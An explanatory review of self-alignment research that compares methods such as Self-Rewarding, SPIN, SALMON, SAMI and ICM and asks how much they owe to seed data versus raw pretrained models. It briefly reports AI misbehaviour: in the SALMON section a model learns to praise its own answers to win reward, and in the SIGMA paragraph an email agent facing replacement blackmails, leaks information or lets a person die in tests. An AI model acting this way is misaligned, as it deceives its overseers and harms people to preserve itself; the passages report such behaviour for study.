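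The reply is convincing but limited. Self-Instruct had already generated far more instructions from a pretrained model with far fewer examples, so a fine-tuned model could probably write a few thousand. However, the researchers didn't train on these prompts, and 30 cases can't show whether a model's requests would stay varied over several rounds.

They make no similar case for replacing Claude 2. Claude 2's choice of checkpoint may have mattered, because the answers kept getting longer and training for too long could have produced a much worse model. The obvious substitute is the model's own judge, but that judge had supplied the rewards, so it would be the least likely to detect a problem.

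### From raw weights to tuned ones, and partly back

Other researchers were already starting from tuned weights when Yuan and colleagues published their method in January 2024. That same month, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no judge. The model answers prompts from an SFT dataset, then is trained with a loss similar to DPO's, using the dataset's answers as preferred and its own as rejected. The new model then generates the next set of rejected answers.

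SPIN started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and used 50,000 examples from the same dataset. The model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same data gave no improvement or made the model worse. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, so the dataset limits how good the model can get. Yuan and colleagues' loop, by contrast, uses its examples only as a starting point.

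Chen and colleagues also describe the dataset's answers as human, although UltraChat is distilled from a chat model. One of the preferred answers in the SPIN paper, about commuting in Southampton, begins with the typical chatbot phrase "I don't have access to current data". The experiment therefore shows a tuned model getting closer to a stronger assistant, and provides little evidence about what human examples can do.

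*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a direct sequel to Self-Rewarding Language Models, also starts from a tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The researchers could therefore skip the 3,200 examples, but they kept the earlier project's evaluation examples and 20,000 of the prompts that Llama 2-Chat had written for it. They also added a task in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer, and DPO then trains it to judge more like the winner.

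After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.92 to 39.44 percent. The first 2.5 points came from SFT on the evaluation examples. The older loop, run from the same start with a similar length control, reached 35.49 percent, so judging the judgments added about 4 points.

The new task also made the judge worse. In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, the one with the higher score won 63 percent of the time. By the second round it won 98 percent of the time, and the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. After all four rounds, the judge agreed with human rankings 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the start. However, it agreed with GPT-4 more often than before about the model's own answers, which are the ones it has to grade in the training loop.

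The paper's abstract concludes that its results point to "self-improving models without human supervision". "Without further human supervision" would be more accurate, and the paper nearly says this elsewhere when it states that the method used no human data beyond the seed model and the evaluation examples. The difference matters because the seed model is much more than a few thousand examples.

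After other projects had shifted to tuned weights, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported starting from pretrained models, and its scores fit that description. Its Llama 3.1 8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.73 percent after SFT on the seed data, far below the Meta-Rewarding model's starting rate of 22.92 percent, though the two projects used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge. The seed data had changed, however, and now contained 5,000 pairs from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, another public dataset, along with 1,871 evaluations. GPT-4o produced the scores for these evaluations, and the researchers kept the cases where its ranking matched the dataset's existing ratings. Yuan and colleagues (2024) had instead used the model they were training to produce such evaluations.

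Wang and colleagues found a reason why self-rewarding loops become less effective. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and over four rounds the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its initial size. DPO learns from the contrast between the two, so its training signal weakens. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the model from just after the seed training throughout the loop, and use its worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary model one step ahead to supply better preferred answers. With both changes, the best unadjusted win rate of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 19.69 to 29.44 percent.

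Wang and colleagues also ran SPIN from the same starting point. It raised the win rate only from 5.96 to 6.83 percent, well short of ordinary self-rewarding. On this evidence, a model improves more from grading its own answers than from repeatedly comparing them with a fixed set of good ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, adapted the loop to mathematics, where the original had done poorly. Their model judges each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, but used a large, partly machine-written seed set. It has 28,889 worked solutions, which OpenAI's o1 model divided into steps, and about 4,200 judgments that o1 wrote. The researchers used a separately trained reward model to pick the steps for o1 to judge, and kept only the judgments that agreed with that model.

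Zhang and colleagues also tested the raw models, so we can see how much of the improvement came from the seed. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 36.1 to 51.3 percent after SFT on the seed, then to 55.7 percent after three rounds of self-rewarding. The seed stage accounted for more than three quarters of the gain. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 55.9 and then to 60.6 percent, so the seed's share was about 60 percent. Yuan and colleagues report no AlpacaEval score for M0, so their gain cannot be divided in the same way.

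| Method | Starting weights | Seed examples | Who wrote the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Raw LLaMA | 3,200 pairs | People |
| Yuan and colleagues | Raw Llama 2 70B | 3,200 pairs, 1,630 evaluations | People; the model itself, filtered by human rankings |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B after SFT | 50,000 conversations | Mostly a chat model |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yuan and colleagues' evaluations | An earlier model, filtered by human rankings |
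| Wang and colleagues | Pretrained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | 5,000 pairs, 1,871 evaluations | Existing datasets; GPT-4o |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base Qwen2.5-Math | 28,889 solutions, about 4,200 judgments | An existing dataset, divided into steps by o1; o1 |

Between 2023 and 2025, self-alignment projects moved from raw pretrained models to instruction-tuned ones, and some then returned to raw models. Over the same period, developers began using stronger models to produce much of the seed data. A developer who starts with raw weights and GPT-4o's judgments may depend on earlier alignment work as much as one who starts with an instruct model.

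### Does the influence of the starting model fade?

If enough rounds of self-rewarding could make up for a poor start, the choice of seed would matter much less. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, present a proof that they can. They measure how unsure a model is with the quantity

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the response to prompt $x$ that the model in round $t$ considers most likely, here called its favorite. If a model always gives its favorite a probability of one half, $\kappa$ is 2. If the probability is one in a thousand, $\kappa$ is 1,000.

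Their first theorem covers a single round of training on $n$ samples. In the hardest cases, the new model still gives its favorite response a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts that is at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. A very unsure starting model therefore needs many samples, whatever the algorithm.

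The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. It counts a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its favorite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less, and it limits the share of failures, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favorite and its runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability the model gives a favorite in any round. The starting model's $\kappa_0$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because $q$ is less than 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

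The bound is weaker than this suggests, because the definition of $c$ includes round zero. If the starting model never gives a favorite a probability below $c$, then $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. An unsure starting model also makes $c$ small, and that part of its influence doesn't fade with more rounds.

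The theorem also defines success as confidence, which is a different thing from quality. The reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, $r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. With this reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a response that is twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely after one round and sixteen times after two. The rounds never change the ranking of responses, so the starting model determines which one comes to dominate. If a raw model's most likely reply to "May I read my friend's diary?" is five more questions, the loop will succeed, by this definition, when the model replies with those five questions almost every time.

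Fu and colleagues treat log-probability as a stand-in for the model's own assessment of quality, and cite studies in which it worked well as a reward for reasoning. Yuan and colleagues instead use a judge that scores answers against written criteria. It can give full marks to an answer the model rarely writes and a 2 to the one it writes most often, so training can change the order of the answers. The criteria and the human rankings behind the evaluation examples affect the result through these scores. Fu and colleagues write that their theory matches Yuan and colleagues' experiments, in which they see fast early gains followed by a plateau. But the gains were nearly the same in both rounds of DPO, at 5.4 points in the first and 5.1 in the second. The theory describes methods that reward a model for being confident, so it doesn't settle whether a judge with a good prompt can make up for a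 poor start.

Wang and colleagues gave the same seed data to Llama models of three sizes and then ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds. The 70-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.96 percent after SFT to 35.57 percent at its best. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 8.73 to 19.92 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model's only from 2.99 to 3.37 percent. A few thousand examples can evidently start the self-rewarding loop, but how much the model improves depends heavily on the pretrained model.

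## The case for starting from the raw model

A third view is that if so much depends on the pretrained model, a handful of human examples in a prompt may be enough. This view treats alignment as a text prediction task. Pretraining text is full of advice, interviews, rules and people applying rules. If a prompt contains the start of a transcript in which an assistant obeys a written list of rules, a good predictor should continue it with another answer that obeys them. Context distillation can then train the model to behave this way without the prompt.

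### A transcript for the model to continue

Sun and colleagues built this pipeline in 2023, called it SELF-ALIGN, and applied it to raw LLaMA-65b to make an assistant named Dromedary.

The raw model first writes its own prompts, starting from 195 seed prompts. Of these, 175 come from Self-Instruct. The researchers wrote the other 20 as examples of questions that a model can't answer on its own or may get wrong, such as what the weather is like in New York. The model produced about 367,000 new prompts from these seeds.

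The raw model then answers the requests, using a prompt that contains 16 principles and five examples. In each example, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" about what kind of question it has been asked and which principles apply. In one, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The assistant notes in its thoughts that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It then tells the user about this limit and names the president as of 2021. The raw model continues this pattern with each new request, so it chooses the relevant principles itself.

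After filtering, 258,878 pairs of requests and answers remained. Sun and colleagues removed the principles, exemplars and internal thoughts, then fine-tuned the raw model on these pairs, a form of context distillation they call "principle engraving". The resulting model's answers were often too short, so in a last step the researchers prompted it to be thorough, collected 358,777 longer answers and fine-tuned the raw model on those instead.

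People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for all this. The only other input was 910 short dialogues, adapted from the Vicuna chatbot project, which taught the model to give its own name.

In the main test, the model picks the better of two answers to each of about 200 questions, split roughly evenly across four categories. Alpaca-65b, in the second column, starts from the same raw LLaMA and is trained in a similar way, but on answers from Text-Davinci-003, which was already aligned.

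| Share correct | Raw LLaMA-65b | Alpaca-65b | Dromedary before the last step | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The comparison with Alpaca most favors starting from the raw model. The model learned more about harmlessness from its own answers than from those of an aligned assistant.

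Harmlessness improved by 20 points, even though none of the five exemplars involves a harmful request. Three of the five show the assistant admitting that it doesn't know something, yet honesty improved by only 2 points, or about one question. Dromedary's answers suggest why. When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, it declined in almost the same words as the exemplar about the president in 2025, then gave a numbered list of reasons not to try. It had apparently learned how to decline from the exemplars, and recognized that it should decline this request from a one-sentence principle and whatever it had learned in pretraining.

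Recognizing when it lacks information is harder for the model, because it has to distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. In one exemplar, the user asks who Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, is, and the assistant says it has no information. The finished Dromedary answered the same question with an invented biography. When asked about today's weather in New York, it gave the city's population and area, although another exemplar covers the weather.

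The multiple-choice scores, however, are weak evidence of how a model will behave, because even a raw model can do well by recognizing the better answer. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) later reported that raw LLaMA-2-70b, with no alignment training, scored 0.91 on harmlessness and 0.86 overall on the same test. A comparison of open-ended answers, judged by GPT-4, is better evidence of behavior. Dromedary beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Dromedary's prompt for this comparison included two sample conversations, one of them adapted from Vicuna's.

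### Which comes first?

Sun and colleagues contrast their method with the usual order, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and then align it. They call their own order "first-align-then-following" because the principles come first and the step for fuller answers comes last. They leave open which order is better.

The labels overstate the contrast. Several of the 16 principles concern helpfulness, and one exemplar shows the assistant writing a program to sort a list, so the model learned to carry out requests while it learned to decline them. Its helpfulness score was 0.86 before the last step and 0.85 after, so that step mainly added length and detail.

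The early answers were short partly because the principles and exemplars took up about 1,800 tokens of a limited context, so the researchers capped each answer at 256 tokens. For Dromedary-2, a successor built on LLaMA-2, they had twice the context and added a sixth exemplar, a well-organized list of ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. They could then drop the last step. SELF-ALIGN is therefore better evidence that a model can learn values and helpfulness together than that values should come first.

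### SALMON and its missing preferences

SALMON, the method behind Dromedary-2, adds reinforcement learning to SELF-ALIGN. Sun and colleagues say their paper gives a "definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback in aligning a model from scratch. Their table of human supervision lists six demonstrations and no preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built on the same raw model.

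The new element is a reward model that takes principles as input. After the SELF-ALIGN stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt and compares them under one principle at a time. Its score for each principle is the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers. The researchers then give the reward model a random selection of principles, some of them reversed, and the principle with the largest difference determines which answer it should prefer. Suppose answer A gets 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while B gets 1, 5 and 5. The largest difference is B's two-point lead on ethics, so A wins if the selection includes the ethical principle in its reversed form.

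Because the reward model relies on written rules to predict which answer is preferred, a developer can change what it rewards by editing the text. During reinforcement learning, the researchers noticed that the model had started to praise its own answers, so they wrote a principle against it. They also tested the reward model on pairs to which they had added a misleading sentence of self-praise. It chose correctly 17.3 percent of the time with ordinary helpfulness principles and 89.8 percent of the time with a principle against self-praise. Ordinary RLHF would have needed new human comparisons to fix this problem.

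The claim to have used no human preferences is another matter. Dromedary-2's inputs were much larger than the table of supervision implies.

| Stage | Principles and examples | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the model's own answers | 17 principles, 6 exemplars | 90,000 prompts from ShareGPT, 40,000 from OpenOrca, 10,000 from Dolly, 10,000 from OpenAssistant |
| Pretraining the reward model | None | 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic, 160,000 preferences from Stanford SHP |
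| Training the reward model to read principles | 10 principles and their opposites | 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 principles, plus 3 against reward hacking | The prompts from the first stage, 7,500 math problems, hand-written bonuses for length and language |

Sun and colleagues describe the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) data as synthetic, but its creators inferred the preferences from Reddit users' votes. The reward model therefore started with 320,000 human preferences, and the zero in the table is accurate only as a count of new annotations. The paper also describes its six exemplars as manually crafted, but one was taken directly from FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna.

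The reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad also appears to come mostly from the borrowed preferences. When trained only on those preferences, it matched human judgments on Anthropic's test pairs 71.8 percent of the time for helpfulness and 70.3 percent for harmlessness. After training on the language model's own comparisons, and with suitable principles in its prompt, it reached 72.1 and 71.2 percent. Dromedary-2 itself, prompted to pick the better answer before reinforcement learning, matched human judgments 68.4 percent of the time for helpfulness and 54.3 percent for harmlessness, where chance would give 50 percent. The test favors the borrowed preferences, since half of them come from the same collection as the test pairs, but it gives no evidence that the model's own judgments could have replaced them.

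Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judge "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response", and they compensate with a bonus for length. An answer of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, earns five extra points of reward on general questions, while longer answers lose points on reasoning questions. This rule is also human supervision, even though it takes only a line of code.

### What survives

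On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, SALMON's model Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 after its supervised stage and 7.37 after reinforcement learning. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained on more than a million human labels, scored 6.88. The supervised stage used 17 principles, six exemplars and a large set of prompts, but none of the 320,000 preferences. That was enough for a raw model to match LLaMA-2-Chat.

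This result supports the raw start much better than the headline claim does. It is also more relevant, because the question is whether a model can become a competent assistant without starting as one. On average, the model scored close to LLaMA-2-Chat, but it did better in the first turn of a conversation (7.48 against 7.04) and worse in the second (6.34 against 6.73). The researchers had kept only the first message of each conversation as a prompt, so the model had little opportunity to learn how to handle a follow-up.

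MT-Bench tests helpfulness, so it can't show that Dromedary-2 was as safe as LLaMA-2-Chat. Helpfulness results also vary by test. On AlpacaEval, even the final Dromedary-2 did worse than LLaMA-2-Chat, beating Text-Davinci-003 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for LLaMA-2-Chat.

The prompts are a further qualification. The first Dromedary generated its own prompts, whereas Dromedary-2 used 150,000 from existing datasets, including messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Discarding ChatGPT's replies removed the most direct way for ChatGPT to influence the model, but the prompts still gave the researchers a realistic sample of what people ask an assistant, which a developer working from scratch wouldn't have.

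The rise from 6.91 to 7.37 doesn't show that AI feedback replaced human feedback, because the reward model was trained on human preferences. The bonus for length probably also raised the score, since GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. To support the claim, the researchers would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on the model's own comparisons.

SALMON also reports a test without the supervised stage, in which the method was applied directly to raw LLaMA-2-70b for 20 to 50 steps. The raw model's overall score on the multiple-choice test was 0.86. Training with principles about honesty raised it to 0.88, the same as LLaMA-2-Chat's, while training with principles about helpfulness or harmlessness lowered it to 0.84. Each change amounts to about four questions, and the raw model already did so well that the test left little room for improvement.

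### Learning the difference a principle makes

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) presents SAMI, a method that needs no exemplars, preferences or reward model. It is based on the hypothesis that a raw model already has a weak statistical link between a principle and the behavior that fulfills it. SAMI trains the model to strengthen this link.

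First, another model writes a set of principles and their opposites, such as keeping summaries concise or making them long. The researchers combine these into short constitutions. The raw model answers the same request under two different constitutions, and they compute how probable each answer is under each one. Training then raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution relative to the mismatched pairs. For a request $x$, constitutions $c_1, \dots, c_C$ and the answers $y_1, \dots, y_C$ written under them, the quantity to maximize is

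$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right)\right].$$

The first logarithm compares different answers under one constitution, and the second compares different constitutions for one answer. The whole expression estimates a lower bound on the conditional mutual information $I(Y;C\mid X)$, which measures how much can be inferred about the constitution from the answer. If a short summary is four times as probable under "be concise" as under "be long", the second logarithm is $\log(4/2.5)$, or about 0.47. It would be 0 if the constitution made no difference, and with two constitutions it can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

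This expression doesn't specify which behavior fits which principle. If a model wrote long summaries when told to be concise and short ones when told to be long, SAMI would reinforce the mistake just as readily. The method therefore depends on the raw model already associating principles with the right behaviors, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that it needs at least a weak association at the start.

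SAMI was tested on two raw models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Each comparison used 250 requests, and for each request GPT-4 judged which of two answers fitted the principles better.

| Task | Raw model | Writer of the principles | Win rate against the raw model | Win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Harmless dialogue | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
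| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

SAMI clearly improves on the raw models, but the dialogue results don't establish that it aligns models better than instruction tuning, as Fränken and colleagues conclude it does. With 250 requests, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so 54 percent is compatible with a tie. After SAMI training, Mistral-7B did no better than its instruction-tuned counterpart at summarizing, and Mixtral had an advantage over that smaller model even before training.

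The small amount of training is perhaps more impressive than the win rates. The final Mistral and Mixtral models were only six gradient steps from the raw ones. So few steps can hardly have taught a model what harmlessness means, which fits the view that the relevant knowledge was already there. A later experiment also fits this view. It trained raw Llama-3-70B on 15 summarizing principles, including one about talking like a pirate. When the trained model could reason first, it beat the raw model 67 percent of the time on five principles it had never seen.

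All the principles came from instruction-tuned assistants, so SAMI as tested depended on earlier alignment. But this dependence would be easy to remove, because the weaker model's principles worked about as well as Claude Opus's, and a person could write a few pairs of opposing principles in an afternoon.

It is harder to tell how raw the pretrained models were. Before any SAMI training, Mistral-7B answered a question about how to pick a lock with an introduction and numbered steps. It already sounded like an assistant, perhaps because of its pretraining data. After SAMI training, it declined to answer, made the doubtful claim that lock picking is illegal in most jurisdictions, and recommended a locksmith.

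### Constitutional AI from raw weights

SELF-ALIGN and SAMI don't use critique and revision, so neither tests whether Constitutional AI needs a helpful model. *Constitutional AI from Base Models* tests this directly. It is one experimenter's self-published account, on GitHub, of some 300 training runs over ten days. The experimenter started from base models to avoid biases that a model may pick up from instruction tuning.

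The experiment started from raw Llama-3.2-3B and fine-tuned it for 500 steps on six human-written answers. The model then answered requests, criticized its answers against 18 principles and revised each answer four times. This produced 42 preference pairs for DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer. Over ten repetitions with 24 jailbreak prompts each, the attack success rate fell from 88.75 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 87.92 percent after DPO, a difference of two successful attacks out of 240.

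The test used 42 pairs, compared with more than 180,000 in Bai and colleagues' pipeline, and is far too small to settle the question. During DPO, the small model learned to tell preferred from rejected answers with 80 to 100 percent accuracy, but its response to attacks barely changed. It had most likely memorized the pairs. An earlier run appeared to reduce attacks by 50.3 percent, but the experimenter later found bugs in the setup, and the improvement varied from 4 to 71 percent between repetitions.

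The failure is weak evidence about raw models. An instruction-tuned model might have learned just as little from 42 pairs, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The experiment's successes are also hard to interpret. The model scored 4.94 out of 5 for helpfulness after training on six answers, but the test had only ten ordinary requests. Before any of this training, the model had also refused direct questions such as how to make a bomb, which is why the experimenter switched to jailbreaks. Those refusals suggest that it already behaved somewhat like an assistant.

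The experimenter estimates that a better test, using 10,000 pairs, would cost $500 to $600, which most university groups could afford.

Zhang's larger replication with Llama 3-8B isn't that test, because Zhang first tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and later used GPT-4o to choose between responses. The collapse that followed is also weak evidence against a raw start. Zhang traced it to repeated emojis in the revised answers, which a simple filter could have removed.

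Current work at a larger scale also starts from tuned models. In SIGMA, for example, a tuned model designs its own training tasks and scores its own answers. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an email agent that faces replacement has the chance to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The rate of such behavior fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent with SIGMA, and to 11.6 percent with a version of deliberative alignment in which the same model also produced its own data. SIGMA is in most respects what advocates of a raw start hope for, since the only human inputs are a written specification and some general guidance. But the model has to work as an agent that drafts a task, submits it for checking and revises it in response to feedback, so it needs more skills at the outset than a model that runs less of the pipeline itself.

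### Raw models as a source of labels

The best large-scale evidence for the raw start concerns a narrower task, labeling. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had raw models label claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" as true or false, without any human labels to learn from. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

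$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others, which it can do if the labels all reflect one idea it recognizes. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labeling both A better than B and B better than A. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and corrects labels one at a time.

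Asking the raw models directly often gave results no better than guessing, even with Anthropic's carefully optimized prompt. But with ICM, raw Llama 3 70B produced helpfulness and harmlessness labels that were more useful for training than crowdworkers' labels. This makes it less likely that SALMON's judge was weak because of a fixed limit in models without human preference training. Sun and colleagues may have had a model that could judge harmlessness but lacked a good way to get it to do so.

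Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the evaluation still depended on an existing product. Even so, the experiment replaced human preferences in the reward with a model's own judgments, a test that SALMON lacked.

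In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four raw models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of everyday moral judgments, each model's labels agreed with people's at least 81 percent of the time and were more accurate than the corresponding chat model's.

In both studies the raw model labels text, which is easier than writing good answers or useful critiques. ICM also works only for concepts already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. A constitution would state such a preference, so this failure supports writing principles down more than it counts against starting from a raw model.

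## Does the seed supply instruction following?

Besides labeling text, a model in a self-alignment pipeline may have to write answers, critiques and revisions on request. Base models often do this badly, and researchers disagree about why. Some think these models lack the ability to follow instructions and have to learn it through tuning. Others think they already have the ability and only need a cue, because a bare question doesn't show that an answer should come next. If a cue is enough, a page of examples could replace the instruction-tuned checkpoint that many pipelines start from.

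The failures of base models fit both explanations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four: a base model may repeat the question, add further questions, give background instead of an answer, or answer in an unhelpful way. A model trained on many exam papers is likely to follow one question with another, even if it could have answered the first one well.

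### Prompts and small datasets as cues

The first evidence that examples act as a cue came from models that are now long out of date. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted raw models of up to 52 billion parameters with 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, and the assistant in each one is polite, helpful and accurate. The models continued in the same manner, well enough for crowdworkers to chat with them. A single conversation seemed to work less well. The researchers didn't have the crowdworkers try a model with no prompt, because it would probably have dropped the dialogue format and failed to mark the end of its reply.

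They then trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, the technique they named context distillation. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have done something different, as their example of a list of numbers from 1 to 63 shows. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not. To get the first kind of behavior without the prompt, they minimized

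$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the 14 conversations, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 percent of the time. Fourteen conversations were thus enough to turn a raw model into a basic assistant, with no help from a tuned model.

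Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the underlying idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned raw LLaMA-65b on 1,000 requests and answers, 750 of them from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of comparisons, and at least as good as those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43 percent. The researchers also checked 50 of the model's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the request.

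Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by having a chat model write an answer and checking how highly its base model ranked each token. For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was ranked first by the base model at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens that differed most had to do with style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

These percentages overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model is always given the chat model's answer up to that point. The chat model's answers averaged about 250 words, so if the base model would have chosen differently at even 5 percent of the positions, its answer could go wrong in a dozen or more places. The differences were largest near the start. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program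 may agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

The better evidence from Lin and colleagues comes from URIAL, a prompt with a general description of the assistant's role and three exemplars. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of answers on a five-point scale. Raw Llama 2 7B scored 3.05 with only a template that marked where the answer should go, 3.32 with plain exemplars and 4.22 with URIAL's exemplars, compared with 4.10 for Llama 2 7B Chat. The URIAL exemplars restate the question, list numbered points and end with a friendly summary, much as ChatGPT did at the time. Answers also grew from 87 to 200 words on average, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preference for long answers in a familiar style.

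A prompt like this can also be partly a product of other models' alignment, even when the model being prompted is raw. Lin and colleagues prompted raw models, but they adapted their description of the assistant from one written for Llama 2 Chat and modeled their exemplars on the style of tuned assistants. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) took its exemplars for raw Llama 2 directly from a tuned model, choosing them from 9,716 answers by GPT-3.5-turbo.

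### Following instructions by accident

If a base model can already respond to requests, training it without any requests might still bring out that ability. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on only the answers from LIMA. They also tried fine-tuning on a single kind of task, such as writing poems. The table compares each model with a version of the same model fine-tuned on both LIMA's requests and its answers, so 50 percent would be a tie.

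| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| SFT on answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| SFT on school math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| SFT on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| SFT on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| SFT on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| SFT on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | Not tested |

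The model trained on poems answered some questions in ordinary prose, such as how the US states got their names. Only the model trained on chess kept to its training task, answering almost everything with a list of moves.

The last row comes closest to isolating the cue. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$ by a probability from a few lines of code:

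$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

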